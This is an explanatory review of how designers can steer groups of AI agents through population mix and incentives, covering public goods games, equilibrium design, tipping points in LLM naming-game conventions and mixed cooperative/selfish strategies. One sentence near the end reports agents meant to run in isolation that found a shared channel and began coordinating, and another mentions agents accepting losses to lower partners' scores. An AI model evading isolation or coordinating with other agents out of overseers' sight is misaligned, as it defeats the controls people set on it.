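# Steering groups of AI agents through population composition and incentives

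## What a designer can set, and how group outcomes are measured

An agent is any program that chooses actions for itself or for a user. In most recent experiments, it is a language model or a strategy that a language model wrote. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions change one another's results, such as trading programs on one exchange or a thousand strangers' AI assistants calling the same online service. The group can do badly even if no agent is trying to cause harm. A designer, meaning an outsider who wants a better result, has two options: choosing which agents take part and changing what each gains from its actions.

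*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Many assistants, each working for a different user, share an API (an interface through which programs call a service) that can serve only so many requests at a time. Each assistant can take as much capacity as it can get or hold back, and if too many take all they can, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants have no information about one another and no channel for agreeing on a norm. Users can't step in because the decisions come too fast and too often to approve one by one, so they give general instructions and the assistants do the rest. In a similar real case, crawlers collecting training data for language models competed so aggressively for access to small code-hosting sites that they accidentally knocked some of them offline.

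Older work on coordinating agents may help less than one would hope. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) notes that this work was often meant for small groups, or assumed that designers could train the agents or inspect their internal states. The operator of a public API can do neither with assistants that belong to strangers.

### The public goods game

The public goods game isolates the incentives in the API case. Each of *n* agents holds 1 unit and either contributes it or keeps it. An assistant that holds back on the API is contributing, and one that floods it is keeping its unit. The contributions are multiplied by *k* and split equally among all *n* agents. If *c* agents contribute, each agent's payoff is *kc/n*, plus 1 if it kept its unit. The analyst assumes that each agent wants a large payoff.

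With *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, one round can end in five ways:

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each keeper gets | Total | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 | 0 |

An agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets back *k/n* = 0.5. If all four agents contribute, each ends up with 2. If one defects by keeping its 1, it ends up with 2.5 and the other three with 1.5. Keeping leaves an agent 0.5 better off than contributing whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. But if all four keep, each ends up with 1, half of what they would have had if all had contributed.

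Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined this kind of situation by two properties: each individual earns more by defecting no matter what the others do, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The public goods game has both properties exactly when *k* lies between 1 and *n*. If *k* is below 1, contributing wastes resources, and if *k* is above *n*, each contributed unit returns more than one unit to its contributor, so there is no dilemma.

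Many games have no dominant strategy. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the usual tool for analysing them, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. The paper proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may randomise. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for the group. In a single round of the public goods game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep, which is the worst row of the table. If the same four agents play forever, there are other equilibria. For example, if each agent contributes until somebody keeps, and then keeps in every later round, a defector gains 0.5 once but averages 1 instead of 2 from then on. Contributing throughout is therefore an equilibrium. Keeping throughout is also still an equilibrium,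 and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

In experiments, people contribute money even though the one-round theory predicts they will contribute nothing. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of these experiments, describes a version of the game with the same parameters. Four students get $5 each, the experimenter doubles whatever they put in, and all four share the result. Their contributions usually total between $8 and $12 out of a possible $20.

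The last column of the table gives welfare efficiency, so that results like these can be compared across games. Welfare efficiency is the total payoff rescaled so that 0 is the worst total the game allows and 1 is the best. Ledyard's survey treats a different scale as standard, the total payoff as a percentage of the maximum. Four keepers score 0 in welfare efficiency but 50% on that scale. The students' contributions come to 0.4–0.6 in welfare efficiency and 70–80% on the percentage scale.

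In the public goods game, welfare efficiency equals the share of contributors, but this isn't true of games in general. Willis and colleagues also use a collective risk dilemma, in which a group averts a disaster if at least half its members contribute, and any further contribution is wasted. With four agents and a benefit of 2 each, the total payoff is highest when exactly two contribute, and a group in which everybody contributes scores only 0.71. A sum of payoffs also doesn't reflect how the payoffs are distributed or how the group affects outsiders. In the public goods game, the row with three contributors scores 0.75 even though the free-rider receives a full unit more than anyone else. A price-fixing ring that extracts as much as possible from its customers scores 1, because the sum doesn't include the customers' payoffs.

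### Changing who plays

Ledyard worried that if people really range from fully selfish to fully altruistic, the outcome of such an experiment could be almost anything, depending on "which subjects walk into the room". He thought poor experimental control was a more likely explanation for the scatter in results. A designer of AI systems can often choose which agents are in the group. A type is a model, an instruction, a preference or a fixed strategy, and the population composition is the share of each type in the group.

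If types ignore one another, the effects of composition add up, so replacing an agent that always keeps with one that always contributes raises the total by 1. If types react to one another, an agent's effect on the group can't be predicted from its own behaviour alone. Willis and colleagues use as reference points a family of strategies that contribute in the first round and afterwards only if enough of the others contributed in the round before. Four agents that each require all three others to contribute will do so in every one of 20 rounds, giving a welfare efficiency of 1. If one of them is replaced with an agent that always keeps, the remaining three contribute once, see only two fellow contributors, and stop. Welfare efficiency over the 20 rounds drops to just under 0.04. If the three had required only one fellow contributor, they would have kept contributing, and welfare efficiency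 would have been 0.75.

A designer can also change an agent's type without swapping the model. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the objective of an agent with mixed motives as a weighted sum, with weight *α* on its own payoff and 1 − *α* on the team's. If the team's payoff is the group total, and contributing lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.5 but raises the total by 1, the agent contributes when *α* is below two thirds. In theory, an instruction that puts slightly more than a third of the weight on the team's payoff is therefore enough. Only experiments can show whether a sentence in a prompt changes a language model's behaviour as the weight does in the formula.

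Models from different vendors may also behave alike. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which agents drew on a simulated resource, and sorts the agents by how they behaved. Of the agents built on Claude, 92% fell into one cooperative type, as did 95% of those built on Nova and 100% of those built on Llama. Human groups are far more varied and include free-riders. The environment contained no dilemma, so this is weak evidence about how the same models would act in one. Still, a designer who mixes three vendors' models for variety should check that the agents behave differently.

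### Changing what actions pay

Suppose the designer keeps the same four agents and pays a bonus of 0.6 to each one that contributes. A contributed unit now returns 1.1 to its contributor, so contributing becomes the dominant strategy. The group produces 4 more units than before, and the bonuses cost the designer 2.4. A fine of 0.6 on keeping has the same effect, and no one pays it once everyone contributes, but someone still has to monitor the agents.

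Such bonuses can add up to more than the gain they produce. Each one must exceed 1 − *k/n*, so the total is slightly over *n* − *k*, while the gain from full contribution is *n*(*k* − 1). With four agents and *k* = 1.2, the designer would pay more than 2.8 for a gain of 0.8. Dawes warned more generally that rewarding or coercing people into cooperation can take more from a society than the cooperation adds.

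A designer can sometimes steer agents by promising payments it never has to make. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a designer who cannot change the rules, forbid anything or fine anyone, and can only promise money for certain outcomes. In its example, two agents each pick a fast or a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it is alone on the fast one and 4 if it is alone on the slow one. If both pick the same provider, each gets half that amount. The designer wants them to pick different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both pick fast, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both pick slow. Fast is now dominant for agent 1 (13 against 4 if the other picks fast, 6 against 2 if the other picks slow), and slow is dominant for agent 2. Agent 1 therefore picks fast and agent 2 picks slow, and the designer pays nothing because neither condition is met.

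Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that, in a finite game, the least a designer must pay to bring about a given outcome is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating from it alone. That sum is zero for a Nash equilibrium, as in the example of the two providers, where the promises only selected one of two existing equilibria. Full contribution in the one-round public goods game is not an equilibrium. Each of the four agents could gain 0.5 by defecting, so the minimum payment is 2. The theorem also assumes that the designer can see what the agents did and that the agents believe the designer's promises.

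All of this assumes that agents pursue the payoffs the designer sets. Dawes distinguished payoffs from utilities, which are whatever drives a person's choices, and pointed out that people vote and give to public television although neither earns them a payoff. Language models may also be driven by something other than payoffs. In the pilot described in *Same Method, Different Task*, 141 agents could stay solvent only by extracting heavily, which would not have harmed anyone else. None extracted the maximum, and between 22 and 32% became insolvent. They may have followed a cooperative script and given the payoffs little attention, though the pilot cannot rule out other explanations. If they did, a bonus might have no effect on such agents.

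### Writing a new game or repairing an old one

How much a designer may change depends on its position. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) distinguishes mechanism design from equilibrium design. In mechanism design, the designer creates the game from scratch, including the mechanism, which is the rule that turns agents' actions or reports into outcomes and payments. In equilibrium design, the designer can only modify the incentives of a given game. An API operator who scraps the rate limit and makes assistants bid for slots is doing mechanism design, while one who keeps the rate limit and adds a surcharge at busy hours is doing equilibrium design. The paper mentions London's Ultra Low Emission Zone as a place where an authority relies on charges because it cannot simply enforce a norm.

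The freedom to write the rules matters most when agents know things that the designer doesn't. As Ledyard notes, people may have reasons to withhold what they know about their own situation, and a mechanism designer can look for strategy-proof rules, under which honest reporting is each agent's best strategy. In equilibrium design, the designer typically starts with more knowledge but less power. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, who named the problem in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2019), assume that the designer knows the whole game and has a fixed budget for subsidies. With unlimited money the problem would be trivial, since the designer could buy any behaviour the system is capable of.

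Najib and Perelli then pose two versions of the problem. Weak implementation requires the designer's goal to hold in at least one Nash equilibrium of the subsidised game. Strong implementation requires at least one equilibrium to exist and the goal to hold in every equilibrium. In the endless public goods game, "everyone contributes forever" holds in one equilibrium without any subsidy, so weak implementation succeeds with a budget of zero. Strong implementation fails at that budget because universal keeping is also an equilibrium. A designer who settles for the weak version relies on the agents to find the good equilibrium by themselves, which Najib and Perelli call the optimistic view.

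### How agents adapt

An incentive that works on the current agents may stop working when they change, and they can change in at least three ways that call for different defences.

The most familiar is learning during play, where an agent adjusts its behaviour to what has happened so far. Even a fixed program can do some of this. The strategies in Willis and colleagues' experiments don't change once the language model has written them, but they respond to the history of the game, which they take as input. Analysts often simplify by treating all the other agents as part of a fixed environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that this is exact while the others hold their behaviour constant, but fails when they are learning as well. For the same reason, a bonus that a designer has tuned to last week's behaviour can fail if the agents are still learning.

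Replacement changes a group's composition without any agent learning. Users drop assistants that earn little and copy the set-ups of users who do better. In every mixed row of the table, a keeper earns exactly 1 more than a contributor in the same group. A user who compares earnings within the group will conclude that keeping is better, although a group of four contributors earns twice as much as a group of four keepers. Willis and colleagues simulate this kind of copying and find that it leads to bad outcomes in large groups.

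The last is deliberate exploitation, in which agents treat the designer's rules as something to beat. Dawes observed that coercive systems, and some reward systems, seem to create a motive for getting around them. In the example with two service providers, the designer's promises are meant to make the agents choose different providers and earn 6 and 4, a total of 10. If the agents can make a binding side deal, they do better by both choosing the fast provider. Agent 1 then collects 13 and agent 2 gets 3, a total of 16, and agent 1 can pay agent 2 enough to leave both better off. The designer, who had expected to pay nothing, now owes 10. This doesn't contradict Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem, which concerns agents who each choose alone.

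## How a committed minority changes a group's convention

Agents often face pure coordination problems, which are easier than the public goods game. In these problems, agents only want to match each other. For example, two assistants that exchange files must use the same date format, but any shared format works equally well for both. Any format that everyone uses is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would stop matching the rest. Such a shared choice, or convention, needs no payments to sustain it. A designer who prefers a different convention can try changing the population composition by adding committed agents, which use the new convention whatever the others do.

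### The naming game

Researchers usually study conventions with the naming game, in which a group has to settle on a name for something. In the version that most experiments use, four steps repeat:

1. The experimenter draws two agents at random.
2. Each picks a name from a list of equally good ones, without seeing the other's pick.
3. If the names match, both agents gain points. If they differ, both lose points.
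4. Each agent adds the two names to its memory, which holds only its most recent encounters.

Most groups end up with a single name, even though nobody rewards group-wide agreement and agents see only their own encounters. At first, agents pick many different names and pairs rarely match. Eventually one name becomes slightly more common by luck. Agents then meet it more often, so it takes up more of their memories and they pick it more, which makes it even more common.

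### Why there is a threshold

This feedback also protects a convention once it exists. Suppose everyone uses an old name, and a designer adds committed agents that always use a new one. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each of the other agents picks the name with the highest expected reward, based on its past encounters. If all names earn the same reward, each agent picks the name its recent partners used most.

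The tipping point follows from this rule. Suppose agents in a large group remember 12 encounters and toss a coin if the two names are tied. If 20% of the group is committed, an ordinary agent meets the new name in one encounter out of five, and the chance that its memory leads it to switch is about 1%. These few switchers make the new name only slightly more common, so they win over hardly anyone else. Fewer than 2% of the ordinary agents use the new name at any time, and those soon switch back.

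With 30% committed agents, 8% of the ordinary agents switch to the new name at first. Everyone then meets the new name in 35% of encounters, and once these encounters have replaced older ones in the agents' memories, 16% of the ordinary agents use it. That share then rises to 27%, 47% and 81%, and after that nearly all of them have switched. The threshold for this runaway growth is just over 24% committed agents. Below it, the new name's spread stalls, and the group returns fully to the old name if the committed agents leave. A committed minority above the threshold can leave once the others have switched, because the new name is now the convention and the same feedback sustains it.

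The threshold is lower when agents have short memories, because chance meetings with committed agents can fill them more easily. If agents remember only three encounters, two meetings with committed agents are enough to make an agent switch, and the threshold drops to 11%. Chance meetings have less effect on long memories, but Centola and colleagues find that the threshold stays well below half even when agents remember more than 100 encounters. The threshold also rises when agents are attached to the old name. With a memory of 12 encounters, it rises from 24% to 29% if agents break ties in favour of the old name instead of at random.

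### The experiment on people

Earlier estimates of the threshold ranged from 10 to 40% and came from formal models or from observing real organisations, where nobody could vary the size of the minority. Centola and colleagues varied it in an experiment. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. Pairs of participants named a picture of a face, earning money if their names matched and losing money if they didn't. After each group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters began promoting a different one.

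In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In each of the five groups with 25 to 31% confederates, most of the other participants adopted it. Between 72 and 100% did so in the groups with up to 27% confederates, and all of them did at 31%. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

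The experiment included only ten groups, but the result fits the proposed mechanism well. Centola and colleagues estimated memory length from participants' individual choices and found that a memory of 9 to 13 encounters predicted 80% of those choices. A model with a memory of 12 encounters predicted a threshold of 24.3% for large groups. The researchers warn against treating 25% as universal, since other memory lengths and incentives would give other thresholds.

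### The experiment on language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the naming game with language models. Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model, each choosing among ten letters with a memory of five encounters. A match added 100 points and a mismatch subtracted 50. The prompt described a game between two players and asked what Player 1 should pick, without mentioning a group. The models were the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four reached agreement, and all but Llama 2 did so within about 30 encounters per agent.

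A group of agents can favor one letter even when the letters are equally good and its members, tested alone, have no preference. The clearest case is a game with two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from chance, yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

The cause is how the model responds to a mixed memory. When an agent has failed to match twice, first playing Q against M and then M against Q, it picks M next 55% of the time. If the letters are swapped, so that it played M against Q and then Q against M, an agent that treated the letters alike would pick Q 55% of the time, but Llama 3.1 picks M 85% of the time. Across all likely memories, M's share reaches 56% by the third encounter, and feedback then amplifies this lead. A test on agents with no memory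 can't detect this bias.

The bias varies with the model and the letters, according to counts in *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), a preprint of the same work with fuller data. Llama 3 also chose M in all 40 groups, but with F and J its groups split 24 to 16. Claude chose M in 26 groups and Q in 14. Forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time, so the evidence for a collective bias in Claude is weak.

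To find the tipping points, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter and then introduced committed agents that always played the other. The preprint lists how many it took to turn the group:

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
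| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold varies between models. Under the majority rule, it would be about 17%, or four agents out of 24, for agents with a memory of five. Claude comes close to that, and its threshold is the same in both directions, as one would expect of a model with little collective bias. Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 groups need 16 committed agents out of 24, which is a majority. Ashery and colleagues explain the asymmetry by how often agents deviate from the convention in their memory. An agent whose memory is full of M hardly ever plays Q, but one whose memory is full of Q still plays M now and then, so it takes fewer committed agents to move a group from Q to M. Comparisons between models are rough, because the Llama 3 groups were larger, had a memory of only three,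 and faced a different time limit.

### Could the models simply know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerged spontaneously. They gave 14 models the game's description and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Fewer predicted how the game would converge. The agents may therefore be reproducing material about such games from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code restricts an agent's options to the most recent name that matched, which builds in part of the agreement.

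Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models take the game to be between two players. They asked several models directly, and every response confirmed it. If agents locked in their first success, as the models recommend, different pairs would lock in different names and the group would never agree. Agents following the textbook would also stick to the established name when a committed minority turned up, but the agents in the experiment didn't.

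This is a good defence of the results on tipping and collective bias. It is a weaker defence of the finding that groups agree, because the reply about the code is mainly that the rule is a standard part of the naming game and acts only on single pairs. A designer may not care where the behaviour comes from if it stays the same in deployment. But behaviour that depends on recognising a familiar game might not carry over to a situation unlike anything in the training data.

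### Larger groups are more predictable

Most of these groups had 24 members. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied much larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* without calling a model at every step. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories, so they recorded the probability that the model picks each word given each memory, and simulated groups from these records. They used Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded, such as "man" and "woman".

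As groups grow, the outcome becomes more certain. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs in a small group, rising to 72%, 98% and then 100% as group size increased. The size at which a group always settles on the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Growth can also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent leans towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay".

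Flint and colleagues explain both effects by the shrinking role of luck. In a small group, whichever word gets ahead in the first few encounters usually wins, so the outcome reflects what agents pick with an empty memory. In a large group these early accidents cancel out. Both words stay in circulation for longer, and the result depends on how agents respond to mixed memories, which may favour the other word. For an infinitely large group, luck disappears altogether and an equation describes the change:

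*dxₖ/dt* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)*

Here *xₖ* is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *Pₖ(i, j)* is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents leaving memory *k*, and the sum counts those arriving. For most models and word pairs, either only one convention is stable, or both are and which one a group reaches depends on its starting point. Since every group starts with empty memories, large groups with the same model and word pair always reach the same convention. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "less" and "more" are an exception, because neither convention is stable and large groups often fail to settle on one.

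A designer who runs a pilot with 20 agents and sees mixed outcomes therefore can't assume that 2,000 agents will give mixed outcomes too.

The share of committed agents needed to change a convention also varies with group size. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, measured this threshold for many pairs of conventions and found that it levels off once groups are large enough. Even then, the threshold differs between pairs, and replacing one convention with another can take a very different share of committed agents from the reverse change. A group that would resist a direct change may also reach the same convention through a sequence of changes. An operator who has tested a convention against one alternative therefore knows little about how well it would resist others.

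### Mixed groups tend to follow the stronger model

Each group so far consisted of copies of a single model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models of different strength from the same family, for example eight agents each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, and each agent started with 20 copies of its model's label in its memory. In each encounter, one agent said a label and the other added it to its memory. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the prompt didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreeing.

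In each of seven model families, the strongest model's label won the most trials out of 108. The label of the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, for instance, won 78% of trials, compared with the third expected by chance. When groups contained only two models in equal numbers, the larger model's label won 67 to 83% of trials in the four families tested. The labels of three similar-sized models from different families won 39, 36 and 25% of trials, much closer to chance.

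Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to stronger models following the majority label in their memory more strictly. Suppose 12 of the 20 labels in an agent's memory are its own. An agent that chose labels in proportion to its memory would say its own label 60% of the time, while one that amplifies the majority would say it more often. The strong model's agents therefore keep repeating their label for longer, and it gradually fills the other agents' memories. A committed agent is the extreme case because nothing it hears changes what it says.

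They turn this into a formula in which each model has an assertion strength *w*, which measures how strongly it amplifies the majority. If *x* is a label's share of what the group says, the share changes at the rate *x*(*wx* − *A*), where *A* is the sum of *wx*² over all labels. For the three Gemma 4 models, the estimates of *w* are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the total, *wx* is 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and *A* is 1.02, so the largest model's label grows fastest, the middle one's grows slowly, and the smallest one's shrinks.

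The predicted changes correlate with the measured ones at 0.65, so considerable noise remains. Minegishi and colleagues also estimated *w* from the same runs it is meant to explain. It is still unknown whether *w* could be measured beforehand and used to predict which model will lead a group. They also conjecture that larger models amplify the majority because they are better at learning from examples in a prompt.

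Mixing models does not necessarily balance a group, because a third of the agents can set the convention without being instructed to hold out. In these experiments, those agents were the more capable ones, but their label was no better than the alternatives.

### When the choice has real consequences

Q and M are equally good conventions. When one convention is better than another, the rule that Centola and colleagues use gives a rough idea of the threshold. Suppose a mismatch earns nothing and agents remember 12 encounters. If matching on the new convention earns twice as much as matching on the old, the threshold falls from 24% to about 10%, because agents switch once a third of their recent partners have used the new one. If it earns half as much, the threshold rises to about 43%. Small committed groups should therefore find it easier to spread a better convention than a worse one.

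It's unclear whether language models would behave this way. The preprint by Ashery and colleagues reports that agents sometimes accepted a loss to reduce their partner's score, even though the prompt described a partnership. A model's collective bias could also work against the better convention. Flint and colleagues found such biases even among words with socially loaded meanings, but both words in a pair earned the same reward and the result affected no one. An agent might well defend a safety rule or its user's instructions more firmly than a letter, or it might give way, and we can't tell which from games about labels.

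The experimenters also paired agents at random, while real assistants may deal repeatedly with the same few partners, know who they are, and remember far more than five encounters. Under the majority rule, longer memories would make conventions harder to overturn. Estimates from human societies give little guidance, since those collected in *Indirect tipping* range from 0.3% for some linguistic and political changes to 40% for women's representation in leadership. Agents do seem likely to form conventions outside such games. *Indirect tipping* mentions agents that were supposed to run in isolation but found a shared channel and developed ways of coordinating within hours.

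The findings should carry over best to file formats, message protocols and names for shared objects, where agents benefit mainly from making the same choice. They should carry over less well to questions with a correct answer, where agents that follow one another can converge on a wrong one, and least well to social dilemmas. An agent in the naming game switches because the committed agents have made the new name more rewarding to use, but in the one-round public goods game, keeping one's endowment remains the dominant strategy however many committed contributors the designer adds.

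## Mixing cooperative and selfish agents

Committed contributors can have more influence when the same group plays repeatedly, because many agents respond to what the group just did. Conditional cooperators, for example, contribute if enough of the others contributed before. A group of them can end up contributing fully or hardly at all, depending on how many other contributors each one requires.

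### Why the average agent doesn't determine the result

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model of such groups, with riots as his main example. Each agent has a threshold, the number of others that must have contributed before it does.

Suppose ten agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The agent with threshold 0 contributes unprompted. The agent with threshold 1 sees one contributor and joins in the next round, the agent with threshold 2 joins the round after, and by the tenth round all ten contribute. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, only the agent with threshold 0 ever contributes, because each of the others needs to see at least two contributors. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but welfare efficiency per round ends up at 0.1 instead of 1.

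Groups with the same average threshold can differ just as much. If five agents have a threshold of 4 and five have a threshold of 5, the average is again 4.5, but nobody ever contributes because nobody goes first. The effect of replacing one agent also depends on which one it is. If an agent that always keeps replaces the one with threshold 9, the original group loses one contributor, but if it replaces the one with threshold 0, the group loses all ten.

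Whether a group keeps contributing also depends on how many agents contribute in the first round. If all ten do, each sees nine others contributing, and no threshold is higher than nine, so even the group with the altered threshold keeps contributing. A designer who can't lower the agents' thresholds may therefore still sustain much of the cooperation by instructing them to contribute in the first round.

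The thresholds from experiments on people can't simply be applied to language models, because the models don't vary in the same way. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-player social dilemma, against their neighbours on a network. On a grid with four neighbours each, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. A version of Llama 4, the model that came closest to the human averages, cooperated in 29% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. Giving each agent a different sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's output is, barely changed this. The agents also reacted differently from people to their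 neighbours' cooperation. A group of copies of one model may therefore lack the few very willing agents that start a chain reaction.

### What "selfish" means to a language model

Willis and colleagues set the agents' types through instructions. They asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to devise a strategy with a given attitude and then write it as code. For the Collective attitude, the prompt used the word "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial". For the Selfish attitude, it used "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all.

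Besides the public goods game and the collective risk dilemma, the agents played a common pool game, in which they harvest a stock that regrows. If every agent holds back, the group takes half the stock each round and the stock recovers fully. An agent that harvests intensively takes twice as much as one that holds back. If all agents harvest intensively in the same round, they use up the stock and have nothing to harvest in later rounds.

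To find out what the instructions did, Willis and colleagues ran each strategy against every possible record of the other agents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. Agents observe only how many others cooperated, so there are 5,461 such records. A strategy's responses to all of them make up its behavioural fingerprint. These are the average cooperation rates:

| Model | Attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
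|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The instructions worked, but much better on some models than on others. In the public goods game, the gap between the Collective and Selfish attitudes is 60 points for Claude and 25 for Gemini. Gemini's typical Collective strategy contributes only if all three other players did, while Claude's and GPT's are closer to requiring just one. The choice of word can also matter. In the common pool game, the word "collective" led all three models to strategies that were closer to the Selfish ones than to those produced by the other three Collective words.

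An average over all records can misrepresent actual play, because three quarters of the records lead up to the seventh and last round, in which Selfish strategies almost always defect. In the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies have an average contribution rate of only 14%, but in every round before the last they contribute far more often than the other models' Selfish strategies.

### How welfare changes with the mix

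Willis and colleagues then combined each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. For every mix, they drew 200 random groups and had each play 20 rounds.

In the public goods game, welfare collapses for Claude and GPT when the Collective share falls to around 40%. The two GPT programs closest to the average of their sets, one Collective and one Selfish, help explain why the drop is so steep. The Collective program contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half the group contributed in the previous round. The Selfish program keeps at first, starts contributing after two rounds in which at least half of the others contributed, and keeps again in the last round. With five agents of each type, the Collective agents contribute throughout, the Selfish ones contribute from round 3 to round 19, and welfare efficiency is 0.93. With four Collective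 agents and six Selfish ones, fewer than half contribute in the first round, everyone keeps from then on, and welfare efficiency is 0.02. If these were the only two programs, the drop would occur just below a 50% Collective share. The measured drop occurs at a lower share, probably because many of the other Collective strategies require fewer contributions from the group.

Gemini groups show no such sharp drop. They do well even when every member is Selfish, because Gemini's Selfish strategies often begin by contributing. GPT groups with a Selfish majority come close to the worst possible result. A designer who knows only that 60% of users asked for a selfish assistant can't tell which of these outcomes to expect.

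In the collective risk dilemma, extra cooperators can lower welfare. Suppose 16 agents have one unit each, and eight must contribute theirs to avert a disaster, which gives every agent a benefit of 2. If nobody contributes, the total payoff is 16. With seven contributors it falls to 9, because they lose their units without averting the disaster, and with eight it rises to 40. Each further contributor lowers the total by 1, to 32 if all 16 contribute. Accordingly, the groups of language-model strategies do best when about half the members are Collective. Claude's groups reach high welfare at about 40%, GPT's at 45% and Gemini's at 50%. Above that, most of the Collective agents keep contributing when the group no longer needs it.

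The common pool game reverses the ranking of the models. Gemini does well there with any mix in groups of four, but in groups of 64 even an all-Collective group reaches a welfare efficiency of only 0.5. Claude and GPT achieve high welfare in all-Collective groups of every size. A test of one model in one game at one group size is therefore weak evidence about other settings. Willis and colleagues never mixed strategies from different models in these tests, and they ran the models at low reasoning effort to save money.

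### Do extra cooperators help, or only feed defectors?

Adding cooperators can raise the total payoff even if they influence nobody. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a public goods game in which ten agents start with 10 tokens each and contribute any share of what they own. The experimenters triple the pool and divide it equally, and agents carry their wealth into the next round. If every agent contributes 55% in the first round, each ends up with 21 tokens. If two of the ten are replaced by anchoring agents, which always contribute everything, the other eight end up with 23.7 tokens each without changing their behaviour. The group has 18 more tokens in total, but the anchors have only 19.2 each, less than the 21 that every agent had without anchors. Testing whether anchors also influence the other agents therefore requires looking at what those agents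 contribute.

Hu and colleagues ran 108 sessions with zero, one or two anchors, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary agents contributed about 55% at first. In the baseline condition of the statistical analysis, their contributions fell by 3.1 percentage points per round without anchors. One anchor (10% of the group) almost stopped the decline, and two (20%) turned it into a rise of about 1.2 points per round. Showing agents what each member had contributed, rather than just the average, helped about as much as one anchor.

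The researchers nevertheless conclude that anchors made the agents more inclined to free-ride. In every round, each agent predicted the others' average contribution. With two anchors, predictions fell about 5 points further below the true average than without anchors, and agents' own contributions fell about 4 points further below their predictions. Much of this may result from how the average is calculated. Hu and colleagues include the anchors, who contribute everything, in the others' average, so ordinary agents must on average contribute less than that figure unless they also contribute everything. If the eight ordinary agents each contribute 60%, the others' average is 69% for every one of them. This 9-point gap is about as large as the two measured effects combined, and it would appear even if no agent had become less generous.

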